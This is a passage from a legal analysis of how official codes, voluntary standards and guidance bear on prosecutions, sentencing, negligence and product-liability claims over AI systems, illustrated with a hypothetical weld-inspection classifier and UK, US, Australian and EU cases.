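No Approved Code deals specifically with AI yet, and HSE's plan for 2026/27 mentions guidance but no new code. The existing code on work equipment can still apply to a machine that contains a model. Section 16 also lets HSE approve all or part of a code written by someone else, but it must first consult and get a minister's consent. An industry document on testing vision systems could therefore become an Approved Code without a vote in Parliament. It would shift the burden of proof only for breaches committed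 after HSE approved it.

Ordinary guidance has no such effect under section 17, but in many prosecutions this matters less because section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* already puts a burden of proof on the accused where the duty is to do what is reasonably practicable. The prosecution has to prove that the firm exposed people to a real risk. The firm must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

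Suppose HSE guidance recommended the weekly check with cracked welds, which costs £2,000 a year, and the pipe firm never did it. The guidance would be evidence of a cheap measure that other firms could use, and the firm would have to explain why the check was not reasonably practicable. An Approved Code would add little, because the firm already has the burden of proof. The code would matter more under a duty that is not limited to what is reasonably practicable, such as the duty to provide suitable work equipment, where the prosecution would otherwise have to prove that the equipment was unsuitable.

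As in the Duni Poppies case, guidance was secondary in the prosecution of Ask Scaffolding Ltd, which pleaded guilty to breaching a work-at-height regulation after an accident. HSE reported a fine of £16,000 and costs of £8,000, and the inspector commented on the importance of working "in accordance with industry guidance".

Section 40 is controversial because it makes the accused prove part of the case. In 1975 an MP asked the government to reverse it, but the minister, Harold Walker, refused, reasoning that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). According to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, Crown Courts later disagreed about the section until the Court of Appeal settled the matter in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002). The court held that the section is compatible with the presumption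 of innocence.

Walker's reasoning works well for the owner of a lathe, who knows the machine and can find out what a guard costs. It is weaker for a firm that bought a classifier and has never seen the training data, because the firm may not know what further tests were possible. A court would probably say the firm should have asked the supplier before relying on the model, which is another reason to require that information in the contract. The supplier has less reason to complain, because it built the model and section 40 also applies to its duties under section 6.

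### Recognised standards and the size of the fine

A voluntary standard can also affect the sentence. Courts in England and Wales follow the Sentencing Council's guideline for health and safety offences. The judge assesses culpability and harm, then looks up a starting point for the fine in a table for firms of the offender's size.

Culpability is high if the firm fell far short of the appropriate standard. The guideline's first example is "failing to put in place measures that are recognised standards in the industry", and others are ignoring employees' concerns and failing to make changes after earlier incidents. Culpability is medium if, for example, the firm had systems but did not follow them well enough. It may be low if the firm made significant efforts that proved inadequate on this occasion.

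The court assesses harm by the risk the firm created, so it can impose a large fine even if nobody was hurt. A risk of the most serious kind of injury falls in category 1 (the highest) if the likelihood was high, category 2 if it was medium and category 3 if it was low. The court may move the offence to a higher category or increase the fine if the firm exposed many people to the risk or actually caused harm.

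This table gives the figures for a large firm, meaning one with a turnover of £50 million or more.

| Harm category | High culpability: starting point (range) | Medium culpability: starting point (range) | Difference in starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2,400,000 (£1,500,000 to £6,000,000) | £1,300,000 (£800,000 to £3,250,000) | £1,100,000 |
| 2 | £1,100,000 (£550,000 to £2,900,000) | £600,000 (£300,000 to £1,500,000) | £500,000 |
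| 3 | £540,000 (£250,000 to £1,450,000) | £300,000 (£130,000 to £750,000) | £240,000 |
| 4 | £240,000 (£120,000 to £700,000) | £130,000 (£50,000 to £350,000) | £110,000 |

Moving from medium to high culpability raises the starting point for the fine by 80 to 85% in every category. The ranges overlap, though, so a bad case of medium culpability can lead to a larger fine than a mild case of high culpability.

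A court would more readily accept an established weld-inspection standard than a draft standard on computer vision as a recognised standard in the industry. The other examples of high culpability may be a greater danger for a firm using AI. If one of the pipe firm's inspectors had emailed a manager to say that the model was missing cracks in polished steel, and the manager did nothing, the prosecution would hardly need an ISO standard to show high culpability. A firm that held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but skipped its own tests would fit the description of medium culpability quite closely.

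The judge should then normally add to the fine any money the firm saved by committing the offence, so that breaking the law is not cheaper than taking precautions. This could matter for AI, because firms often install it to save on staff. A guilty plea at the first opportunity usually reduces the fine by a third.

Suppose the pipe firm has a turnover of £30 million, which makes it a medium-sized organisation, and saved £60,000 by cutting inspections it should have kept. The court places the offence in harm category 2 and finds nothing else that would change the fine.

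| Culpability | Starting point | With savings added | After an early guilty plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | £450,000 | £510,000 | £340,000 |
| Medium | £240,000 | £300,000 | £200,000 |
| Low | £40,000 | £100,000 | About £67,000 |

A record of how the firm chose and tested its method could therefore help the firm at sentencing even if the court rejects the method. The record would be evidence of significant effort, and moving from high to low culpability would save the firm about £273,000 in this example.

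### Very large organisations

The Sentencing Council sets no ranges for organisations whose turnover very greatly exceeds £50 million. Its guideline used to say that it "may be necessary" to go outside the range for large organisations in these cases. Since amendments on 1 June 2025 (Sentencing Council, 2025), it has said that courts "should consider" doing so. It also now warns judges against simply multiplying the figures for large organisations.

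There is still no turnover threshold for a "very large" organisation. The Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments* (2025) records that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland found courts differing considerably over which organisations count, and warned of "wildly differing" fines. The Council maintained that in most cases it will be obvious whether an organisation is very large. Gough Square Chambers' *Sentencing VLOs* (2025) lists a court decision that treated a turnover of £700 million as very large. Osborne Clarke's *Sentencing Council confirms amendments to guidelines in England and Wales* (2025) expects the amendments to make little practical difference, because judges were already going beyond the guideline range for such companies.

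Fines may still be harder on small firms. Gough Square Chambers also reports that Tesco, with a turnover of £50 billion, was fined £7.5 million for selling unsafe food. That fine was 0.015% of Tesco's turnover, while £450,000 would be 1.5% of the pipe firm's. The comparison is rough because Tesco was sentenced under a different guideline, but it suggests that a fine large enough to worry a pipe maker might not worry the largest suppliers of AI.

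### Guidance in corporate manslaughter cases

If a cracked weld kills someone, prosecutors can consider a charge of corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross breach of a duty of care and a substantial failing by senior management. Section 8 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* requires jurors deciding whether a breach was gross to consider whether the organisation broke health and safety legislation, how serious that failure was, and how great a risk of death it created. They may also consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the organisation encouraged the failure, and "have regard to any health and safety guidance" related to it.

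The Act defines such guidance as a code, manual or similar publication from an authority that enforces safety law. HSE's guidance qualifies, but NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 do not. The UK government's cyber security code for AI presumably does not either, since the department that issued it does not enforce safety law. The distinction has limited effect, because the same section lets jurors consider anything else they think relevant. A prosecutor could still call an expert to explain that careful firms test their classifiers the way an ISO standard describes.

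At sentencing, failure to follow recognised industry standards may also indicate that the organisation fell far short of what it should have done, under the Sentencing Council's *Corporate manslaughter* guideline. A systematic departure from good practice is worse than an isolated one. The starting point for a medium-sized organisation's fine is £3 million in the more serious category of offence and £2 million in the other. For a large organisation, the starting points are £7.5 million and £5 million. The court will also ordinarily order the organisation to publicise its conviction.

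### The American general duty clause

Under American law, the government has to prove more of the case. Where no specific standard covers a danger, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, can rely on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act 1970. The clause requires employers to keep the workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA must show that:

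- a hazard existed;
- the employer or its industry recognised it;
- it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm;
- a feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it.

A consensus standard can help with two of these points. If a committee of manufacturers has written a standard about a danger, an employer in that industry will struggle to argue that nobody recognised the danger, and the measures in the standard are evidence of what is feasible. For example, OSHA has no specific standard for industrial robots, so the American consensus standard on robot safety is useful to its inspectors. Under OSHA's manual, however, inspectors are not ordinarily to use the clause to enforce provisions that say "should", and much of the guidance on AI is worded that way.

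An employer's own documents can also prove that it recognized a hazard. After a killer whale drowned a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida in 2010, OSHA cited the company under the clause, and a federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014. SeaWorld's own safety precautions helped to show that it knew the whales were dangerous. An American pipe firm's test report on missed cracks could be used in the same way. But a firm that kept no report would still be judged by what its industry knew, and would have no evidence that it had controlled the risk.

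The clause protects only the employer's own employees. If the cracked pipe burst at a customer's site, OSHA could not use the clause against the pipe firm for the danger to the customer's staff, but section 3 of the British Act would apply. The penalties are also smaller. From January 2025 the maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and up to ten times that for a wilful or repeated one.

### Australian codes

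Under Australia's model safety law, which most states and territories have adopted, a court can use an approved code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and of what was reasonably practicable. A British court might use good guidance in much the same way.

Since 2018, Queensland has required businesses to follow an approved code or manage the risk in another way that gives an equivalent or higher standard of safety. New South Wales introduced a similar rule in July 2026. A firm that does neither breaches this duty, whereas in Britain departing from a code only helps to prove some other breach. In practice, firms have nearly the same choice under both systems, because HSE also expects an alternative to be at least as effective.

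The rule applies only to approved codes. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, has issued guidance on AI and other digital technology. Food Processing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* summarises its point that introducing or changing such technology can create or alter risks. A Queensland firm does not have to match that guidance in the way it would an approved code.

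New South Wales also legislated on AI directly in early 2026, when its parliament passed an Act on "digital work systems", a term that covers algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. The Act mainly concerns software that allocates or monitors work, and it requires employers to consider problems such as excessive workloads, unreasonable performance targets and intrusive surveillance. It also provides for union officials to inspect a system when they suspect a breach. Some of its provisions may not yet be in force.

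A classifier that only sorts photographs of welds would raise few of these problems. If the software also set how many doubtful images an inspector had to clear each hour, the employer's safety duty would cover that workload. The British general duty probably covers the risk already, but a specific provision makes the risk harder for an employer to overlook.

### Prosecutions involving AI

As of December 2026, HSE does not appear to have prosecuted anyone over the failure of an AI system. The best-known criminal case involving one is the prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez in Arizona, which was brought under ordinary criminal law, not workplace safety law. In 2024 the self-driving car company Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in California for giving federal investigators a false report about a crash, not for the way its car drove.

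The lack of British cases is only weak evidence that AI at work is safe, because HSE's enforcement model rarely leads to prosecution where the benchmark is interpretative and nobody has died. Some cases may also be hard to spot, because a press release about a worker trapped by a robot might mention the missing guard but not the software that moved the arm. The first British prosecution to involve AI may well concern a failing like the missing guard, since a prosecutor with a choice of charges would sensibly pick the one with a defined standard.

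## Standards as evidence in negligence and product liability claims

Suppose one of the pipe firm's cracked joints bursts and scalds a worker at a customer's factory. The worker can sue for damages whether or not HSE prosecutes. The claim cannot rest on the firm's general duties under the 1974 Act, because section 47 rules out civil claims for breaching them, so the worker's lawyer would argue negligence. The worker would have to prove that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable firm would have taken, and that this caused the injury. In a prosecution under the Act, by contrast, the firm has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

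Most of the argument would be about the standard of care, meaning how much care was reasonable. Judges weighed industry practice long before AI standards existed. Their decisions in cases about tugboats, hospitals and knitting factories are still a good guide to how they will treat an AI classifier.

### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. A gale blew up off New Jersey and each tug lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With one, the crews could have heard the weather warnings in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The American judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, held the tugs' owner liable, although most towing companies did not supply radios either. (The owner had to pay only half the value of the barges, which had sunk partly because their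 own pumps failed.)

Hand accepted that common practice in a trade is usually reasonable. But he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so the courts must ultimately decide what care is required. He added that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

That language was more dramatic than the facts. According to the extract from the opinion that the economist Jim Whitney uses in teaching, one towing line supplied radios, the others relied on their crews' own sets, and an adequate set cost little. Hand was therefore choosing between two existing practices and did not need to condemn a settled one.

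This makes the case more useful for AI, where practice is usually mixed too. Some firms test a classifier on their own photographs, while others trust the supplier's figures. A claimant can cite the careful firms to show that the test is affordable, and a court can then find the others negligent without deciding that the whole industry is wrong. The case would be much less helpful to a claimant who thought the pipe firm should have paid an outside laboratory £400,000 a year to re-examine every weld.

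### When professional practice protects a defendant

English courts defer more to common practice when the defendant is a professional. Under the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept what the doctor did as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. Mr Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital gave him without a relaxant drug. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether to use one, and his claim failed.

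This test can protect a careless practice because others in the profession share it. The House of Lords addressed that problem in 1997, in a case about Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old in hospital with croup who had repeated trouble breathing. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway. isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a case summary for surveyors, quotes the key passage, under which a judge may find a doctor negligent despite supporting expert opinion if that opinion is not shown to be "reasonable or responsible". In practice, the opinion must have a logical basis. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* records that the family still lost because the judges found the defence experts' view logical. The Lords expected judges to reject a competent expert's view very seldom.

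Since a Supreme Court decision in 2015, the Bolam test has no longer governed a doctor's duty to advise patients, according to Tan (2024) in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains that the test still determines which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to mention. The profession therefore decides which treatments are medically sensible, but a doctor cannot fail to mention one just because they prefer another.

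English courts apply the *Bolam* test to other skilled occupations, so a software company might try to use it. Its expert would say that many competent engineers rely on general test photographs and never ask for samples of the customer's own steel. After *Bolitho*, the expert would also have to explain why. The time needed to collect samples might be a good enough reason if it were months, but hardly if it were an afternoon.

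American courts may be less willing to defer to what AI engineers accept as good practice. Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI engineers, unlike doctors, do not belong to a licensed profession that regulates itself. A careless doctor can lose the right to practise as well as the lawsuit, which gives a court some reason to trust what the medical profession accepts as good practice.

### Relying on an official code

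An employer that follows an official code is better protected than one that merely does what its competitors do. The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011). Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years the noise there averaged about 85 decibels over the working day, and it slightly damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice set the limit at 90 decibels. Each increase of 3 decibels doubles the energy of the sound, so the code permitted about three times the noise energy that had harmed her.

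The code included a warning that its limit would not remove all risk, because some people have more sensitive ears than others. Employers therefore could not claim that harm below 90 decibels was unforeseeable. The question was whether they could rely on the government's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

The court applied a test from 1968, under which an employer may follow a recognised practice unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be "clearly bad". An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to do more than average about it. But a later judge said that courts should be slow to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow".

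Mrs Baker lost by three votes to two. The majority held that the average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a consultation made the terms of a stricter European directive widely known, and then had two years to introduce ear protection. The judges who considered the case came to very different dates for when liability for negligence began:

| Judges | Average employer | Better-informed employer |
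|---|---|---|
| Trial judge and Supreme Court majority | January 1990 | Start of 1985 |
| Court of Appeal | January 1988 | Late 1983 |
| Supreme Court minority | Late 1970s | Late 1970s |

The minority had a good argument that by 1976 employers should have known from the code and other published material that noise below the limit could damage hearing, and that ear protection would not have been very expensive. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the majority answered that the guidance was official and clear, and that a prudent employer could rely on it in running its business.

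The better-informed employers were Pretty Polly and a company in the Courtaulds group, whose managers understood the risk by early 1983. The trial judge admitted that it seemed unattractive to treat firms with safety departments and medical officers more harshly than those "who wallow in relative ignorance", but thought this followed from a test that depends on what each employer knew. The two companies paid nothing, because none of the employees who sued them proved that the work had damaged their hearing.

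The evidence against Courtaulds included its own lobbying. The company had opposed an early draft of the European directive because of the cost, without arguing that the risk was minimal, and the Court of Appeal took this as a sign that the company could no longer think the risk acceptable. AI companies also comment on draft standards, and one that objects to a proposed test only because it is expensive may be creating evidence that it knew why the test was needed.

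The pipe firm could rely on *Baker* only if there were a comparable code. The 1972 code set a noise limit based on years of research into hearing loss. Neither NIST's framework nor the British cyber security code sets a limit for missed cracks. If HSE published a test for weld classifiers with a maximum rate of missed cracks, a firm whose classifier passed would have a defence like the knitting companies'. That defence would weaken once the firm's own weekly checks showed that the model missed cracks in polished steel.

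Avoiding tests to limit liability would be a mistake, because an employer must keep reasonably up to date with what others know, and failing to test is itself evidence of carelessness. The rule about greater knowledge is likely to matter most for the companies that develop models, since they usually test them far more than their customers do. These companies should not expect the two years that the court allowed factories to set up hearing protection programmes, because a software company can often send out an update overnight.

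### What standards prove in American courts

Hurwitz and Lu looked for patterns in how American courts use standards from all sources. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", and for the names of standards bodies near product liability terms. They then read the results and kept 107 cases with a substantive discussion of standards. The decisions they describe mostly concern ordinary equipment such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets.

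The parties in these cases offered standards as evidence of quite different things. The table gives an example of each. (ANSI, ASTM, ASME and IEEE are all organisations that publish technical standards.)

| What the standard was meant to prove | Example | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty | *Syngenta* (2017): the company had allegedly undertaken to follow an industry policy | Refused to treat the policy as a duty |
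| Lack of care, or a defect | *Bhoodai* (2022): ISO standards | Accepted them as one factor, but not as proof of a breach in themselves |
| That a safer design was possible | *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008): an ANSI standard that came out after the machine was made | Admitted it |
| What the industry knew | *Fillingane* (2002): a 1975 IEEE standard, as proof of what people knew in 1974 | Held that it could not prove this by itself |
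| That the user was at fault | *Whyte v. Stanley Works*: an ASME standard on hammers | Excluded it, because jurors might think it bound the user |
| A false claim of compliance | *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023): a seller that advertised ASTM compliance, allegedly without testing for it | Allowed an expert to give evidence on it |
| Whether punitive damages were justified | *Hernandez v. Crown* (2015): a forklift that met ANSI and OSHA standards | Rejected punitive damages before trial |

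Whether a claimant can rely on a standard published after an injury can depend on what the claimant wants to prove. Suppose a weld fails and injures a worker in 2027, and the European standard on the accuracy of computer vision comes out in 2028. The worker could probably use the standard to show that a better test had been possible, but would probably need further evidence to show that the firm should have known about the test in 2027.

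Who a standard is for also matters. Several courts have excluded OSHA's rules from cases against manufacturers because those rules apply to employers and could mislead the jury. A claimant who accused the pipe firm of ignoring EN 18286 would face the same objection, since that standard is for AI providers.

Many of the disputes were about expert witnesses. American judges can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable, and some have excluded experts who listed standards in a report without applying them to the facts. Where no standard fits exactly, some courts let an expert use an equivalent one and leave the jury to decide how much weight it deserves. Experts on AI will often need that freedom, because they may have to argue from a standard for human weld inspectors or for ordinary software and explain why it is close enough.

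Breaking a law is more serious than departing from a voluntary standard. In many American states, someone who breaks a safety statute is automatically treated as careless if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident. Even then, the breach must be logically connected to the carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a New York court held that a defendant's lack of a medical licence did not by itself prove that the treatment was careless. The same reasoning should apply even more strongly to a firm that tested its classifier thoroughly but never applied for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

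### How far to trust the survey

Hurwitz and Lu's main finding is that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and departure from one is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Most of the exceptions come from legislation. Some states presume that a product is not defective if it meets certain federal standards, and federal law sometimes blocks a claim altogether.

"Almost never" and "rarely" are impressions, because the article gives no count of the cases in which compliance or departure settled the matter. Its sample is not comprehensive, as the authors acknowledge, and covers only reported decisions in which a judge discussed standards. No judge writes an opinion if a claimant's lawyer drops a case on learning that the manufacturer met every standard, or if a manufacturer settles because it plainly ignored one. Standards may therefore decide more disputes than the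 survey suggests.

The authors also disclose that they used ChatGPT. One author and a research assistant found and summarised the cases and wrote memos on the main issues. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro then looked for further patterns and drafted the two parts of the article that report the survey and apply it to AI, which the author revised. The checks included asking the model whether it had made anything up, which is not a reliable test. At least one mistake remains in a footnote, which cites *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, a combination of the names of two separate cases that the article cites correctly elsewhere.

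A lawyer should therefore look up any of these decisions before relying on it. The central finding is safer to rely on than the footnotes because it agrees with *The T. J. Hooper* and with the standard American summaries of negligence law, which were written without ChatGPT.

### Whether courts already apply NIST's framework

The two decisions behind Fryc's claim that courts already use NIST's framework to define reasonable care are older than the framework, so neither court could have used it. Fryc cites only one AI case, to support the different point that claimants are treating chatbots as products. If courts did use the framework to define reasonable care, the pipe firm's American competitors would have little choice but to follow it.

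*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim, that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through American negligence law. It relies on the tugboat case to explain the duty of care. That decision shows that a court can demand more than common practice, but not that a court will demand NIST's framework. If judges ultimately decide what is reasonable, they can also decide that following the framework was not enough.

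The litigator Elizabeth Och (2026) makes a more cautious forecast in *Negligence & AI*. She expects courts to base the measure of reasonable care on industry practice, voluntary frameworks, companies' internal policies and expert evidence, with inconsistent results from court to court. Defendants will say that no settled standard existed at the time and that the claimant is judging them with hindsight.

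Hurwitz and Lu expect experts to use AI standards to explain what careful development looks like well before any court treats one as the measure of care, and that seems the best reading of the evidence so far. A company that ignores NIST's framework should expect to explain why, but no decision cited by Fryc or by Hurwitz and Lu treats ignoring it as negligence.

Claimants may find causation harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose the pipe firm skipped a monthly test that published guidance recommended, but the test photographs contained no cracks of the kind that caused the accident. Skipping the test would look careless, but running it would not have prevented the accident. Och adds that updates and retraining can make it hard to establish which version of a model was running when the harm occurred. A version log can settle that question, whether or not the answer helps the firm that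 kept it.

### Defective products

An injured person may also be able to sue under product liability law. In its strict form, this requires proof that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings, and standards play a different part in each.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, so industry standards have little relevance to whether one exists. If a damaged file made one customer's copy of a weld classifier misread photographs, a court would compare that copy with the others. If the classifier missed cracks in polished steel for every customer, the problem would be its design, and a standard may help show that a safer design was feasible. In warning cases, courts have let claimants use voluntary standards as a measure of what the label should have said.

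States disagree about whether a manufacturer may tell the jury that its design met the standards. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a case about a scaffold, that a manufacturer may not use such evidence to defend its design against a strict liability claim. The court reasoned, in a passage Hurwitz and Lu quote, that the evidence "diverts attention from the product's attributes" to the manufacturer's conduct and to the opinion of a standards body. Illinois lets jurors hear the evidence but does not treat it as a complete defence. California admits evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing what an alternative design would have cost.

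For AI, the more common approach, which admits evidence that a product complied with standards and lets the claimant argue that those standards are too weak, seems better than Pennsylvania's rule, which excludes such evidence. Jurors have to weigh the risks of a design against its benefits, and evidence of what other engineers thought feasible could help them. Few jurors will have their own idea of what failure rate is acceptable for a vision model. Pennsylvania's rule still has a clear logic, because a scaffold that collapses is just as dangerous if its maker followed every standard, and manufacturers often help to write the standards.

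If a company sells the same software in every state, its records of following NIST's framework might help it in Chicago but be kept from the jury in Philadelphia, at least on a strict liability claim about design. The Pennsylvania decision and the survey both count against Fryc's suggestion that following NIST or ISO standards could settle most strict liability cases involving AI.

An American defendant can also argue that software is a service, because programs that run on the supplier's computers and change every week have little in common with physical products such as ladders. If a court agrees, strict product liability may not apply.

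### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled that argument with its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules. Only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury, medically diagnosable psychological harm or damage to private property. In early 2025 the EU dropped a companion proposal on AI liability, as Kierans and colleagues note, so negligence claims still depend on national law.

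A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But under Article 10 the court must presume a defect in certain situations. The example used here is a pipe that bursts at a factory in Rotterdam.

| When the court presumes a defect | Example |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order | The pipe firm will not hand over its inspection records |
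| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that is meant to prevent this kind of harm | The joint had a dangerous crack, contrary to EU law on pressure equipment |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The pipe burst at normal pressure |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely | The claimant cannot work out why the classifier failed, but can show that it probably had a fault |

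The defendant can try to rebut the presumption in each case.

Departing from a voluntary standard is not one of the directive's grounds for presuming a product defective. The directive refers to mandatory requirements in EU or national law, and a standard does not become mandatory because it offers a convenient way to meet one. The omission makes sense. If departing from a harmonised standard made a product presumptively defective, a provider that used another method, as the AI Act allows, would face that presumption in any claim over harm the product caused.

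Voluntary standards can still matter indirectly. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements when they decide how safe people may expect a product to be, and a standard can help to explain those requirements. A claimant who relies on technical complexity has to show only that a defect is likely, and evidence that the developer skipped a widely used test might be enough. A manufacturer that followed the standard can cite it in response to a claim that it breached the underlying requirement, but compliance with the standard is not a general defence. The directive excuses a manufacturer if legal requirements caused the defect, and a voluntary standard would not normally count as a legal requirement.

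If a high-risk AI system breaches the AI Act's accuracy requirement, a claimant could probably use the breach to obtain the presumption. That requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so until then claimants will need other safety laws or one of the other routes. It is less clear whether a breach of the duty to have a quality management system would count, since that duty concerns the company more than the product.

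The pipe firm's position in the Rotterdam case is simpler because the worker would be suing over the pipe. EU law requires the joints of pressure equipment to be free of defects that make it unsafe. The firm could not excuse a dangerous crack by showing how it had looked for defects or which AI standards it had followed. It might then try to recover its loss from the software company under their contract.

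### Punitive damages

Ordinary damages compensate the claimant. American juries can add punitive damages if the defendant behaved badly enough, for instance by consciously disregarding a danger. English courts very rarely award similar damages.

Compliance with standards helps a defendant more against punitive damages than in the rest of the case. A company that followed the recognised standard may still have sold a defective product, but it is hard to call that company indifferent to safety. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally reject punitive damages against companies that complied, and that failing to adopt known safety guidance can support an award.

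The protection depends on what else the company knew. Fryc lists cases in which courts allowed punitive damages despite compliance. In one, the manufacturer had resisted safer designs to save money, and in another, it knew of a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned anyone. As in *Baker*, a company cannot rely on a standard that it has reason to believe is inadequate.

### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

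*Benavides v. Tesla* is the largest test so far of these rules on an automated system. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had bent down to look for his dropped phone. Tesla blamed him, noting that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

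Both sides had a voluntary document to rely on. Tesla used SAE J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels and classifies systems like Autopilot as level 2, meaning that the driver must supervise at all times. According to Hurwitz and Lu, the claimants asked the judge to exclude the standard as prejudicial, and the judge refused. J3016 is a set of definitions, so a company can correctly classify its system as level 2 and still do too little to make sure that drivers supervise it.

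The claimants had safety recommendations that the NTSB issued in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash in Florida. The agency asked Tesla and other manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find better ways of detecting whether the driver was paying attention. The NTSB cannot compel a company to do either. The recommendations were valuable to the claimants because they gave Tesla a specific warning, from an expert public body, more than a year before the crash.

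In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It put the claimants' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much the recommendations contributed. The result fits the wider pattern, since the judge let the jury hear about a recognised standard in Tesla's favour and the jury still found the company liable.

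The verdict also contrasts with the Tempe case, where prosecutors charged only the operator. A civil jury can divide responsibility between an inattentive driver and the company that designed the system. Tesla said it would appeal, and the punitive damages, more than four-fifths of what it owes, are an obvious target. Whatever the outcome of the appeal, a jury's verdict does not bind other courts.

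Tesla's customers have used the same standard against the company. Hurwitz and Lu report that the parties in a class action about the name "Full Self-Driving" argued over whether Tesla's advertising implied a higher level of automation than the cars had. The standard could help to show what buyers had reason to expect, even though it was no use as a measure of safety.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

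Neither side in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* had a comparable standard to use. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had formed a relationship with one of its chatbots, that the harm was foreseeable, and that the company had failed to build in protections for children.

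In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the main claims go ahead. The judge declined, at that early stage, to accept the company's argument that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The ruling suggests that courts may handle these claims much as they handle claims about other products. The judge did not decide what a careful chatbot company would have done.

No later ruling in the case is likely to do so, because reports in January 2026 said the parties had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, subject to the court's approval. Hurwitz and Lu expect more early settlements of this kind, which would leave companies with few precedents but could still lead them to change their products.

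Garcia's case might have helped to resolve how courts should treat such changes as evidence. If a company adds protections for teenagers after a lawsuit, the next claimant will want to use them to prove that they were possible all along. American courts generally exclude later improvements as evidence of earlier fault, so that companies are not discouraged from making them. Courts may admit them, however, to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. Judges developed that distinction for products that seldom changed after they were sold. A chatbot may change several times between the injury and the trial, and the two sides can argue about each update.

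## Approval of AI in aircraft, vehicles, medical devices and nuclear plants

A chatbot company can release an update without prior approval and defend it in court years later, but aircraft makers, pacemaker makers and nuclear reactor operators must convince a regulator before their products are used. Regulators in these three sectors seldom need to fine an applicant who departs from a standard, because they can ask for more evidence, and the applicant cannot sell or operate the product while gathering it.

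When Ryan and colleagues warn of sanctions, they name DO-178C, ISO 14971 and ISO 26262, which all come from sectors with a specialist safety regulator. Whether a company can safely depart from one of these standards depends on what the law requires, how the regulator treats the standard, what the company must show instead, and what the regulator can do if it isn't persuaded.

### Acceptable means of compliance in aviation

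American and European rules for large aircraft require designers to make a catastrophic failure extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. The rules don't specify how to write software, so engineers usually follow DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the equivalent ED-12C.

Aviation regulators link the standard to the law by naming it as an "acceptable means of compliance". *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls DO-178C "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of satisfying the rules. The circular is not mandatory, so applicants can show compliance in another way, but those who choose its method must follow it "in all applicable respects".

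*Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes AMC as soft law that carries a presumption of compliance, as the EU's harmonised standards do. A firm that uses another method must prove compliance itself. For software, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), on DO-178C, also requires the alternative to give an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for each product.

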